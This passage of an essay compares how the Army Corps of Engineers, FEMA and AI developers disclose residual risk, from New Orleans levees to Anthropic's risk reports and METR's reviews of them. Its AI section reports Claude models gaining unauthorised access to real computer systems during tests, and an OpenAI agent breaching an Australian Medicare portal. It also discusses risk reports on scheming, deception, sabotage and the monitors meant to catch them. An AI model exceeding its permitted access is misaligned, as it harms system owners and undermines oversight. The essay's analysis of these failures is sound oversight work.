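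The Society responded with two inquiries. An outside commission under Sherwood Boehlert, a former congressman, examined how the Society handles money for such reviews and recommended changes to guard against conflicts of interest. The Society's own committee on professional conduct spent 13 months on the complaint and brought no charges. D. Wayne Klotz, the Society's president, said the result should reaffirm confidence in the Society's findings on New Orleans. Seed did not reply to ENR's request for comment.

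The clearance isn't strong evidence, because the Society was judging its own members. The panel's writing is more informative. The panel shared the Berkeley engineers' doubts about IPET's claim that the designers could not have anticipated the problem, and its June 2007 report found that the Corps' designers had erred on the unsafe side in reading their soil data. If the Corps had bought the panel's silence, the panel would hardly have written that. But the panel may have been gentler about the rebuilding, the other half of Seed's complaint, and the lack of charges doesn't show whether it was. Seed wasn't a neutral judge either, because he had helped to lead the rival investigation.

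The $1.1 million payment was the wrong arrangement even if it changed nothing. Boehlert's commission evidently thought the Society's procedures needed work, and a resident with no training in soil mechanics could not tell whether the payment had changed anything.

### The flood-risk maps of June 2007

By then the Senate committee that investigated Katrina had recommended that the Corps give the public "real-time information" about the protection its levees offered. On 20 June 2007 the Corps published IPET's maps of the flood risk in New Orleans, based on the city's defences as they stood on 1 June.

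In its news release, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2007) explains how IPET estimated the city's flood risk. The team simulated 152 possible hurricanes, from storms with a 2% chance of occurring in any year to storms with a 0.02% chance, and applied each storm's surge and waves to a model of the 350-mile defence system. The model included the height, soil and upkeep of more than 135 stretches of levee and floodwall and 350 gates, pumping stations and other weak points. The team combined the likelihood of each storm with the chance that the defences would fail to calculate the yearly chance of flooding to different depths in each part of the city. It also estimated deaths and property losses, using the population from before Katrina. Many residents had not come back, so these loss estimates were probably too high for 2007, but this didn't affect the depth estimates.

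The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the results showed a 1-in-500 chance each year that more than six feet of water would cover nearly all of the city, and a 1-in-100 chance that up to six feet would cover about a third of it. For dozens of blocks, the chance of significant flooding was twice as high. If the defences had stayed the same over a 30-year mortgage, the chance of the citywide flood in that time would have been about 6%.

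Dwight and Joann Carter, a school maintenance worker and a school cook, had already rebuilt their house in Gentilly, a neighbourhood that Katrina had wiped out. Following the federal guidelines of the time, they had raised it about three feet above the ground. The new maps showed that the area had a 1-in-100 chance each year of eight feet of water, which would put about five feet in their living room. "I wish they'd told us that," Joann Carter said.

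These maps were the most useful thing the Corps published for New Orleans residents in these years. They gave a flood depth and a probability for each neighbourhood, including those where the Corps' repairs had hardly helped. (FEMA's 2016 insurance map, drawn after the Corps had strengthened the system, was much more reassuring.) But by the time the Corps' maps came out, people had been rebuilding for almost two years, and many of them, like the Carters, had already spent their money.

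Donald Powell, who coordinated the recovery for the Bush administration, said people were asking whether they could trust the Corps, and answered that "this team was independent." The team, IPET, was only partly independent. Many of its members came from universities and private firms, but the commander of the Corps had created it and the Corps published its results. Mayor Ray Nagin wanted assurance that the data were reliable. He added that identifying the risk did not solve the problem, and that residents deserved the protection they had gone without.

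Outsiders also found the maps hard to check. IPET published them before the technical volume that explained the calculations, saying it wanted to inform the public as soon as possible. A draft of that volume came out twenty weeks later, on 7 November, and an appendix table gave the wrong elevations for Lakeview and Hoey's Basin. The June maps had shown that work done since Katrina would make floods 5.5 feet shallower in Lakeview and 4.5 feet shallower in Hoey's Basin, and people now questioned whether those improvements were real.

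IPET's risk team rechecked its analysis over a weekend and concluded that the error was only in the table and that the maps had used the correct elevations. GeoPrac's *IPET Risk Maps Released in June for New Orleans Are CORRECT* (2007) reproduces the team's statement, in which Link apologised for any worry caused. The explanation is plausible, and IPET was right to correct the record quickly. But the team that made the mistake also checked the analysis, while both outside panels were still reviewing the draft. If IPET had published the calculations with the maps, outsiders could have looked for errors from the first day.

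The Corps had several reasons to be frank in June 2007. Katrina had already destroyed any confidence in the old levees, so the Corps had little reassurance left to protect. The maps showed future danger and contained no criticism of anyone at the Corps for the past. They also partly served its interests, because they showed that its repairs had made Lakeview safer. In August it published a second set showing the risk once its planned improvements were finished. Together, the two sets gave the Corps a good argument for completing the work, a few months before it was due to present Congress with even more expensive options.

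The Corps wanted both credit for its repairs and money for the next project, so the maps weren't purely a statement against interest. A reader can't tell from the maps which motive was stronger. The best reason to believe the maps is that IPET eventually published its method and let two outside panels examine it.

### Grading the rest of the country's levees

Most levees never get a study like IPET's. The Corps set up its Levee Safety Program in 2006 and now gives each of the roughly 2,200 levee systems in it a Levee Safety Action Classification, the grade from 1 to 5 that Davis and Munger describe.

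The USACE guide for levee sponsors describes three levels of effort for rating a levee. A screening uses existing data, the levee's past performance and engineering judgment. A semi-quantitative assessment examines specific ways the levee could fail and estimates the risk to the nearest order of magnitude. A fully quantitative assessment calculates a figure for the risk. The local sponsor takes part throughout by supplying records, walking the levee with the inspectors, joining the assessment team and reviewing the findings. The Corps needs the sponsor's knowledge, but the arrangement also gives a role in the assessment to a party that may not welcome a bad rating. Some sponsors have objected strongly to how the Corps uses these ratings.

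The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Levee Safety Action Classification (LSAC) Table*, an appendix to a draft circular, sets out what should follow from each grade:

| Grade | Work on the levee | When to tell the community | Priority for reducing the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very high risk | Start interim measures immediately; monitor more often | On an expedited timetable | Very high |
| 2, high | Start interim measures; monitor more often | On an expedited timetable | High |
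| 3, moderate | Interim measures as appropriate; routine monitoring | In a timely manner | A priority |
| 4, low | Interim measures if appropriate; routine monitoring | As appropriate | Reduce to as low as practicable |
| 5, very low | Continue routine monitoring and maintenance | As appropriate | None given |

A levee gets "no verdict" if the Corps has too little information to grade it. For all five grades in the table, the Corps also calls for up-to-date emergency plans and flood maps, and for making sure people know about warnings and evacuation. It recommends flood insurance at every grade, including the best. FEMA also recommends insurance to people behind accredited levees, where it is mostly optional.

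The grades are easy to misread. The Corps grades each levee's risk relative to others in its programme, so "low" means low for a Corps levee. That helps the agency decide where to spend money first, but it is less useful to someone choosing a house. The sponsors' guide gives an example of two equally sound levees that face the same floods, one with a farmer's field behind it and the other with a small city. The city's levee carries the higher risk because a breach there would do more harm, but any one person behind either levee is equally likely to be flooded. A family in a lone farmhouse could read "low risk" and wrongly conclude that it was safer than people in the city.

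The grade omits the chance that water will spill over an unbroken levee. The Corps calculates that chance but gives the figure to the sponsor, so residents may not see it unless the sponsor passes it on.

In the *2025 Infrastructure Report Card*, 84% of levees are rated low or very low risk, 13% moderate, and 3% high or very high, but these shares cover only levees that have been assessed. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Levee Portfolio Report* of March 2018 acknowledges that about 15,000 miles of levees in its inventory lie outside the Corps' programme and are in unknown condition, and that an unknown number of other levees are missing from the inventory.

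### When no repair is ready

The same report says there may be "reluctance to share risk information with the public" when no one has yet found an immediate and workable way to reduce the risk. The sentence, as senators quoted it later that year, doesn't identify who is reluctant. It could be the Corps' own staff, the sponsors or both.

A respectable argument for waiting is that a resident who learns only that a levee is "very high risk" can't tell whether it needs a new valve or a new wall, and may panic or give up. In October 2018 the senators managing a water resources bill criticised the Corps for publicising grades without specific repairs and cost estimates. They wanted the Corps to work out both with local sponsors, and to have outside reviewers examine how useful and reliable the grading process was. A 2020 law now requires the Corps to identify a levee's deficiencies and recommend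 remedies.

Waiting is still a bad policy for the worst levees. A household can buy insurance, plan an evacuation or decide not to move in long before anyone has designed a repair, and residents most need to know about the risk when their levee has no affordable repair. The Corps seems to recognise this, since its own table calls for telling people fastest where the risk is highest, whether or not there is a solution. Its public page *Flood Risk General Information* also makes it a key priority to get accurate and timely information to people behind levees so that they can act, though the Corps leaves the sponsor to lead the planning of what to do next.

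The public can find the results in the National Levee Database, which the Corps opened to everyone in 2011. The U.S. Army's *Updated National Levee Database Now Available* reports that the database held condition and risk information for about 2,000 levee systems by the time of its 2018 overhaul. The Corps updated the website again in February 2024, and the U.S. Army's *National Levee Database, the resource you may not know you need* explains that residents can enter an address to find a levee's age and height and what lies behind it. *National Levee Database* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, confirms that the database is public and covers levees' condition and the people and buildings at risk if they fail. The Corps normally updates its entries after scheduled inspections.

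A resident looking up an ordinary levee in 2026 can therefore learn a fair amount, but only from a summary. The Carters got a flood depth and a probability for their own neighbourhood because a catastrophe had already happened, the Senate was demanding answers and the Corps had a programme to fund. Few towns with a weak levee can put that much pressure on its builder before a flood.

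## AI developers reporting on their own models

Unlike the Corps in New Orleans, a few AI developers have begun to publish assessments of their own risks before any comparable disaster. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, comes closest to stating a residual risk outright. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules, commits the company to analysing "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations" and to publishing a risk report every three to six months.

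### What only the developer can see

An outsider can't test a model without knowing it exists. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that is apparently more powerful than the best one Anthropic sells. The company disclosed the model in its August report and doesn't plan to release it.

Developers also know how they trained their models and what went wrong. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes several mistakes that Anthropic admitted in August. In one case, the company trained a model directly on examples of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what its developers intend, during a production run. In another, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without restrictions or monitoring. Anthropic also logs how its staff use the models. Automated monitors search those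 logs, and researchers read about 50 of the flagged sessions a week.

A developer knows less about how others use its models than about its own use. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges this gap for governments and other companies that use its models.

Calling the risk low helps a developer sell its models and raise money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, notes that by late October Anthropic had filed to list its shares on the stock market. A low-risk finding also makes approval easier under the company's own policy. The chief executive and one designated officer can normally approve a risk report, but if they want to proceed mainly because rivals' models would pose much the same danger anyway, the board and an independent trust must approve it too. In February, Anthropic used its low-risk findings to argue that continuing to develop AI passed a cost-benefit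 test for society.

Developers also have some incentives to overstate risk. A developer that describes its model as dangerous is also advertising how capable it is, and Anthropic's reputation for caution probably attracts some customers and staff. Finding that a model is dangerous also has smaller consequences for the developer than it appears to. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research centre on AI governance, points out that a model that could automate research would commit Anthropic to pursuing goals that the company says are not hard commitments. On balance, developers still seem likely to be biased towards reassurance, but this is less certain than it is for a levee owner seeking certification.

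### How a risk report is built

Anthropic's experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the designated officer approve it. At least 200 employees receive the full text. The public version may leave out trade secrets, private information, details that could help someone cause harm, and anything the law requires the company to withhold, but Anthropic promises to acknowledge each cut. In an April 2026 report on a single model, Anthropic also cited commercial sensitivity as a reason for cuts where publication would bring too little public benefit.

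For each danger, the report describes how the harm could happen, what the models can do, what safeguards are in place and how much risk is left. The February report covered four dangers and focused on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model.

| Danger | What Anthropic believed about the model | Main safeguards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model sabotages an organisation that uses it | It has no consistent dangerous goals and can't deceive well enough to invalidate the tests | Monitoring, security controls, audits of the model's behaviour | "Very low but not negligible" |
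| AI automates research and development, and technology advances too fast to control | It is far from able to do this | Monitoring for new abilities and dangerous goals | "Very low" |
| Individuals or small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | It knows a great deal of biology and chemistry | Filters on requests and answers, vetting of exempt users, protection against theft of the model | "Very low but not negligible" |
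| Better-funded groups make new weapons of this kind | It can't yet give such groups meaningful help | Monitoring for new abilities | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August set out the argument about misalignment more formally. As Mowshowitz describes it, Anthropic divided the main risk into three kinds: misalignment that it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects most of what a model does, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular situations. It then split each into three factors:

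R = p₁h₁u₁ + p₂h₂u₂ + p₃h₃u₃

Here p is the probability that this kind of misalignment occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the fraction of that harm that the safeguards fail to prevent. The calculation is nearly the same as the one for levees in the first section, but with safeguards as a separate factor. Anthropic mostly used phrases where a flood engineer would use numbers. For example, it called severe and pervasive unknown misalignment "very unlikely" and thought safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting catastrophe.

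Phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" are hard to multiply. One reader might take them to mean 1 in 1,000 and 70%, which leaves a 0.03% chance of a catastrophe that the safeguards don't stop. Another might take them to mean 1 in 20 and 60%, which leaves a 2% chance. Both readings are normal, but the results differ by a factor of more than 60.

The factors also depend on each other. Anthropic first claims that its models probably can't reason, plan and act in secret. Much of the rest of its argument relies on this, because the company treats not having observed any plots as evidence that there are none. If the first claim is wrong, the misalignment is more likely to exist and the safeguards are less likely to catch it. Anthropic acknowledged that several other claims would then fail. Mowshowitz thinks the company didn't allow enough for this when it estimated how well the safeguards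 would work.

In August Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. It said that its arguments probably still supported "very low" and that it had raised the rating out of caution. Mowshowitz leaned towards "medium" and complained that nobody has strictly defined the difference between these ratings. His complaint is fair, but the change is still informative. Anthropic was about to sell shares and had little to gain from announcing that its models had become riskier. Because both ratings came from the same company, readers can also at least see which way its opinion moved.

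### Who can order an outside opinion

Anthropic began seeking outside comment before its policy provided for it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, an early assessment, together with an internal review and a review by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) saw drafts with and without the redactions, and did so again for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered a February report on Claude Opus 4.6.

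The policy now requires an external review only when a report both covers a model capable enough to automate AI research and omits so much from its public version that a reader couldn't judge the conclusion. Anthropic decides whether a model is that capable and sets the definition, which it has revised more than once this year. The second condition is harder to evade because any one of the chief executive, the designated officer, the board or the trust can declare it met.

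That trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can also order a review itself. It received this power on 29 April 2026, along with the power to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's policy updates (2026). Its members hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. In July, Anthropic (2026) announced the latest appointment, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not ordered a review as of the August report, and he thought it should do so next time.

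METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight and say they relied solely on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

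The policy promises better terms for formal external reviews. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and apart from confidential information they may publish what they like, including complaints about the company's conduct. Jurkovic and colleagues also expect different terms in future. A veto does damage even if the company never uses it, because the public would probably never hear about a review the company stopped.

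### METR's review of the automated-research section

In May 2026 METR published its review of Anthropic's February section on automated research and development. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from such automation was "very low" because Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't replace even the company's entry-level researchers, and so was a long way from automating AI research as a whole.

By the time Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6, most of its automated tests had become too easy to determine whether the model could match an entry-level researcher. On one set of research tasks, the model did about as well as the test could measure. On another, it scored 0.613, just above the 0.6 threshold at which Anthropic could no longer use the test to rule out that level of ability. The company therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, which asked whether the model could become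 a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows what that sentence left out. Five of the 16 people first gave an answer that implied a higher risk. Anthropic had already disclosed this in a separate document about the model, explaining that on follow-up the five either turned out to have had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model. But in correspondence with METR, Anthropic added that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a no. An accurate summary would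 have said that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one gave no direct answer.

METR was more worried about the question itself. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had privately put the chance at 40%, they would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. Because the survey can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 40% risk, it can't support a verdict of "very low".

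The wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. Respondents read that the survey was one of the main inputs for "ruling out" a higher danger level, and the crucial table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. Anthropic then followed up only with people whose answers suggested more risk, so the follow-up could only lower the count of such answers. METR, which had only summaries of the follow-up conversations, saw no sign of strong pressure in them and rated the problem as minor.

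METR's doubts about surveys came partly from its own research. In a trial it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. That mistake would make a model look more capable than it is, the opposite of what METR feared here, but the result is still a good reason not to rely on what staff think a model could do.

METR also found two gaps in Anthropic's reasoning. First, Anthropic assumed that AI would automate AI research before other dangerous fields, such as weapons research. METR thought this was likely but wanted an argument for it. Second, AI research could speed up dramatically without full automation, for example if models wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction.

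METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though it says it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the original report. Since the model's release, METR had tested it, and the public had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a key field of research. Those observations are much more likely if the model can't do this than if it can, so they support the conclusion in a way that the survey couldn't.

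The verdict Anthropic published in February turned out to be right, but Anthropic hadn't shown good grounds for it at the time. Similarly, a weak levee that survives its first winter because the river stays low doesn't vindicate an engineer who certified it without testing the soil. Showing good grounds matters more for models like the one Anthropic is keeping in-house, because there will be no months of public use to make up for a poor argument.

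The review was also slow. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and finished on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review didn't cover. METR wrote two versions, one on the report as it stood and one anticipating Anthropic's corrections, and advised readers to use the first. METR expected Anthropic to clarify that one survey respondent had never directly answered and to add that the survey had asked only about "modest" improvements to the surrounding software, but neither correction affected the verdict.

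METR recommended a larger survey, neutral wording and an option such as "<1% chance". It also asked for evidence that would show a change earlier. The August report included a new test of this kind, made from real problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. According to Mowshowitz, the unreleased model found the root cause of 62.8% of the problems, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, Anthropic's newest released model in the comparison. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. That threshold is the company's own judgment, but outsiders can at least track how close the scores are to it.

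### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI and Google DeepMind report mainly model by model. OpenAI issues a "system card" with each major model. Under its Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, staff assess whether a model has reached a "high" or "critical" level of some dangerous ability and whether the safeguards are sufficient for that level. An internal advisory group reviews fuller reports and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works much the same way, with "critical capability levels" for dangers such as cyberattacks. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a separate report comparing the model with those levels.

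These documents resemble a levee's 100-year certificate. They state whether the model passed a given threshold, and a specialist can dispute the tests. They don't usually add up the risk that remains across everything the company runs. Anthropic's reports try to assess that total risk, which is closer to what a government or an insurer needs to know, but they describe it with an adjective that nobody can check directly. Even a rough range of probabilities from all three companies would help.

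### Admitting incidents

In 2026 developers also began to publish accounts of incidents involving their own models. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and by 9 September it had disclosed a fourth. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the first three to a misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case from its own tests on 4 August.

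These admissions are more believable than a general assurance because they damaged Anthropic and the owners of the affected systems could have contradicted a false account. But the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman who had questioned the company, points out in a letter that Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic went public within a week of starting the review. The earliest incident had happened in April, and because nobody at Anthropic noticed it for about three months, the company could not warn the people whose systems its models had entered.

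The delay is also evidence about the safeguards. In August Anthropic argued that a model trying to cause a catastrophe would probably have to try several times, and that its monitors would catch at least one attempt. Mowshowitz objects that models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and that Anthropic noticed only after OpenAI's troubles prompted a search. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic's argument concerns its internal use of its models and the first three incidents occurred in an outside company's environment. Still, the delay is a reason to be less confident that the absence of an alert means nothing has happened.

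The August report contained a more surprising admission, which no rival's disclosure had prompted. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The gap was still open when the February report listed such filters among the main safeguards. The Corps had made a similar mistake in New Orleans, where its levees were lower than its own records showed. In August Anthropic also changed one of its February verdicts on weapons from "very low" to "low".

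By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune (October 2026). In one, an agent breached an Australian government portal holding data on Medicare, the public health insurance system. Information Age (November 2026) reports that the breach happened in June and that the government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". An account published months later can help researchers and regulators, but it comes too late for the system's owner to limit the damage.

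The number of incidents developers admit is a poor basis for ranking them. A long list may come from dangerous models, careful monitoring or unusual candour, and a company that never searches its logs will have nothing to report.

### What the law requires

Until recently, AI developers' reporting on their own models was voluntary. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice now require some of it, mainly from the largest developers. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding.

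| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: code of practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer must state | Its safety framework; with each new model, a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risk and of any outsiders' part in it | Its safety framework and similar reports on new models | A framework, and a report on each high-risk model explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable |
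| To whom | The public; the state's emergency services office also receives summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The public and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office; the public gets summaries where they are needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What it may leave out | Trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security; it must justify the cuts and keep the full text for five years | Much the same | Sensitive details from the public summaries, but very little from the AI Office's copy |
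| Deadline for serious incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Penalties, including for false statements | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to official requests |
| Position in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties in force since August 2025; the European Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026 |

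The US Congress had several bills on the subject before it but had passed none.

California's law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception is sensible, since without it lawyers would advise companies to say as little as possible. But it leaves little protection against the kind of sincere bias that Moore and colleagues describe. Anthropic's miscounted survey answer would probably fall within the exception.

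SB 53's fines are also small. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. Europe's penalties are large enough to matter even to the biggest companies.

California's reporting deadline would not have covered most of the incidents of 2026. The law's definition of a critical safety incident generally requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, with an exception for some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. If an agent broke into a stranger's computer and hurt nobody, the incident would usually not qualify. When an incident does qualify, the developer must tell the state, but the law does not require it to tell the computer's owner.

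None of the three requires a developer to publish a probability. The European code comes closest to requiring a statement of residual risk, because the developer must set its own criteria for acceptable risk and explain how the model meets them. But that explanation goes to the AI Office, and a hospital or bank deciding whether to rely on the model may see only a summary.

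## The insurer that draws the map: FEMA and its private rivals

FEMA's flood insurance map leaves out most of what a resident behind a levee needs to know, even though an insurer seems better placed than a builder to be honest about residual risk. An insurer loses money when it underestimates the risk, and FEMA's programme has about 4.5 million policies and provides most of the flood cover in the United States.

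### One line on the map

FEMA maps several flood zones, but the most important boundary is the edge of the area a 100-year flood would cover. Inside it, federal law requires most owners with a mortgage to buy flood insurance. Route Fifty's *Scrambling for High Ground in FEMA Flood Map Disputes* (2015) reports that the zones can also affect local building rules and that research has found lower house prices in floodplains. A house with a 1.1% chance of flooding each year is inside the boundary and one with a 0.9% chance is outside, although their chances over 30 years are similar, at 28% and 24%. A house with a 0.1% chance each year, or 3% over 30 years, is also outside.

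The line on FEMA's map helps people behind an accredited levee even less. The invented town in the first section has a 0.5% chance each year of a breach that would put at least eight feet of water in its streets. But once FEMA accredits the levee, the map shows most of the town outside the line and doesn't give the depth or probability of such a flood.

FEMA relies on others to certify levees. In 2008, when the Corps stopped certifying the levees around Natomas in Sacramento, FEMA put the area back in the high-risk zone. Congress has been more willing to give levees credit on the maps than to pass the proposals for showing residual risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, FEMA followed instructions from Congress in changing its maps so that they can show levees that fall short of the 100-year standard.

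### Why the insurer didn't say more

A private insurer that underestimates its risks eventually runs out of money, but FEMA's programme can borrow from the Treasury. By 2014, after Katrina and Superstorm Sandy, it was $24 billion in debt, according to *Drawing the Line* (2014), an article about map disputes in New England. Frank (2026) writes in *Trump administration fights Republican effort to lower flood insurance costs* that decades of discounted insurance had led the government to understate the flood risk of millions of properties.

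Politicians also influence the rates. Congress limits most yearly increases to 18%, so a premium that has to triple takes seven years to do so. FEMA had planned to launch a new pricing system in October 2020, a month before the presidential election, but President Trump delayed it by a year.

FEMA also needs local cooperation. Towns join the programme voluntarily, and residents can buy federal cover only if their town has joined and adopted FEMA's map and building rules. For *Drawing lines*, a study of how FEMA redraws its maps, Pralle (2018) interviewed federal officials, floodplain experts and people in Syracuse, New York. They agreed that insurance costs were central to the negotiations. One interviewee said that most communities wanted the smallest flood zones they could get, but did not object if accurate data supported them. Pralle is more critical, and argues that towns end up discussing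 the cost of being in a flood zone rather than the danger of a flood.

When FEMA changes a draft flood map, more buildings leave the high-risk zone than enter it. This counts against the suspicion of some residents of Maine and Massachusetts that FEMA was enlarging flood zones to make more people buy insurance, though an insurer in debt could well be tempted to do so.

### Appeals that shrink the zone

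FEMA must give communities 90 days to appeal a proposed change, according to its *Flood Hazard Determination Notices for Preliminary Flood Insurance Studies, Physical Map Revisions*. Under FEMA's guidance in *Appeals and Comments*, anyone appealing must show that better methods, assumptions or data exist, and FEMA checks whether the new analysis is technically sound. This is reasonable, since a town may know things about its own drainage that FEMA doesn't.

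People mostly appeal against mistakes that cost them money. Suppose a draft map wrongly puts 500 safe buildings inside the flood zone and leaves 500 risky ones outside. The owners of 400 of the safe buildings appeal, and FEMA rightly agrees with all of them, but no owner of a risky building appeals to be put in.

| | Draft map | After appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Safe buildings wrongly inside the zone | 500 | 100 |
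| Risky buildings wrongly outside | 500 | 500 |
| All mistakes | 1,000 | 600 |
| Buildings in the zone, compared with the true number | Correct | 400 too few |

Every appeal in the example is justified, and the final map has fewer mistakes than the draft. But five out of six remaining mistakes are now falsely reassuring, and the zone as a whole is too small.

Lea and Pralle (2021), in *To Appeal and Amend*, compared the preliminary and current versions of recently updated maps and found that, on net, more than 20,000 buildings moved out of the high-risk zone. FEMA changed the zones more often in places with more expensive homes, newer buildings and a larger white share of the population. We would expect this pattern if success depends on being able to pay an engineer. It doesn't show that FEMA was wrong to move these buildings, because richer owners may have been better at getting real mistakes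 fixed.

Some individual cases are harder to excuse. Common Dreams (2014) summarises an investigation by journalist Bill Dedman, who found that FEMA had moved expensive condominiums and mansions from the highest-risk zones to lower-risk ones more than 500 times. At least some of the properties had flooded before, and local officials had objected. The owners saved up to 97% on their premiums and could still claim for flood damage.

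The most notorious case is Camp Mystic, a girls' summer camp on the Guadalupe River in Texas. FEMA repeatedly agreed to remove buildings there from its 100-year flood map, eventually removing dozens, which eased oversight while the camp expanded. On 4 July 2025 the river flooded the camp and killed at least 27 people. In the Maxwell School's *Pralle Featured in Associated Press, NY Times Articles on FEMA Flood Map* (2025), Pralle calls it "particularly disturbing" that a camp responsible for so many young people got exemptions from basic flood rules. Some cabins stood in a mapped floodway, where water runs fast, according to an essay from the Nelson Institute at the University of Wisconsin.

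FEMA may have followed its own rules. An owner can usually get a building removed from the flood map by showing that the ground it stands on is above the level of the 100-year flood. But a larger flood could still reach a cabin a few inches above that level, and the removal doesn't measure that risk. Because FEMA gives only a yes-or-no answer, a camp can easily mistake the removal for a finding that the building is safe.

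### New Orleans, 2009 to 2016

After Katrina, FEMA's early draft flood maps put huge parts of the New Orleans area in the high-risk zone, and the city rejected them. Jared Munster, the city's director of safety and permits, spent seven years lobbying for better ones. In WGBH's *New Maps Label Much Of New Orleans Out Of Flood Hazard Area* (2016), he says the drafts did not account for the work going into the levees.

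His argument was a good one. The federal government spent about $14.5 billion on new defences, which the Corps designed to withstand a 100-year flood. Once they were finished, a map that ignored them would have been wrong and would have raised the cost of living in the city. FEMA's *Risk MAP Success Story* describes how the agency worked with the Corps and local communities from 2011, meeting weekly with the Corps. Local officials supplied data and reviewed the results throughout.

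The final maps replaced maps from 1984. They took effect on 30 September 2016 and moved more than half of New Orleans' population out of the high-risk zone. According to Biz New Orleans' *New Maps Say New Orleans Is Much Less Vulnerable To Floods*, Mayor Mitch Landrieu expected about 53% of the city's 85,000 policies to get cheaper and about 3% to get more expensive. A homeowner paying about $960 a year would save about $460. Andy Horowitz, a historian at Tulane University, looked up places he knew had been under 10 or 12 feet of water during Katrina. Many of them no longer needed insurance, and he thought he must be using the website wrongly.

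Munster and Landrieu both welcomed the maps but still told people to buy insurance. Munster warned residents not to feel safe "just because a piece of paper says you're going to be safe." His warning is more believable because he had spent seven years trying to get that piece of paper. But advice is much weaker than a legal requirement. WGBH reports that studies have found people generally don't buy flood insurance unless they have to.

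The Corps' 2007 maps had been far more alarming, partly because the Corps hadn't yet rebuilt the defences. But the two sets would have differed even without the rebuilding, because the citywide flood on the Corps' maps had a 1-in-500 chance each year. FEMA's line leaves out houses that only such a rare flood would reach, however deep the water.

Ivan Maddox of Intermap, a firm that makes flood maps for private insurers, told WGBH it was "crazy" to call New Orleans anything but high to very high risk. He blamed the lower rating on the politics of redevelopment and property values. Intermap had analysed thousands of coastal properties that year and found virtually no difference in flood risk between FEMA's high- and low-risk zones. Maddox was selling a rival product, and the city's lobbying doesn't prove that the final maps were wrong, since the defences had improved. The bigger problem was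 that the two sides spent seven years arguing over whether neighbourhoods belonged in the high-risk zone. Either answer would have left residents without the flood depths and probabilities that the Corps had given them in 2007.

### Prices that include levee risk

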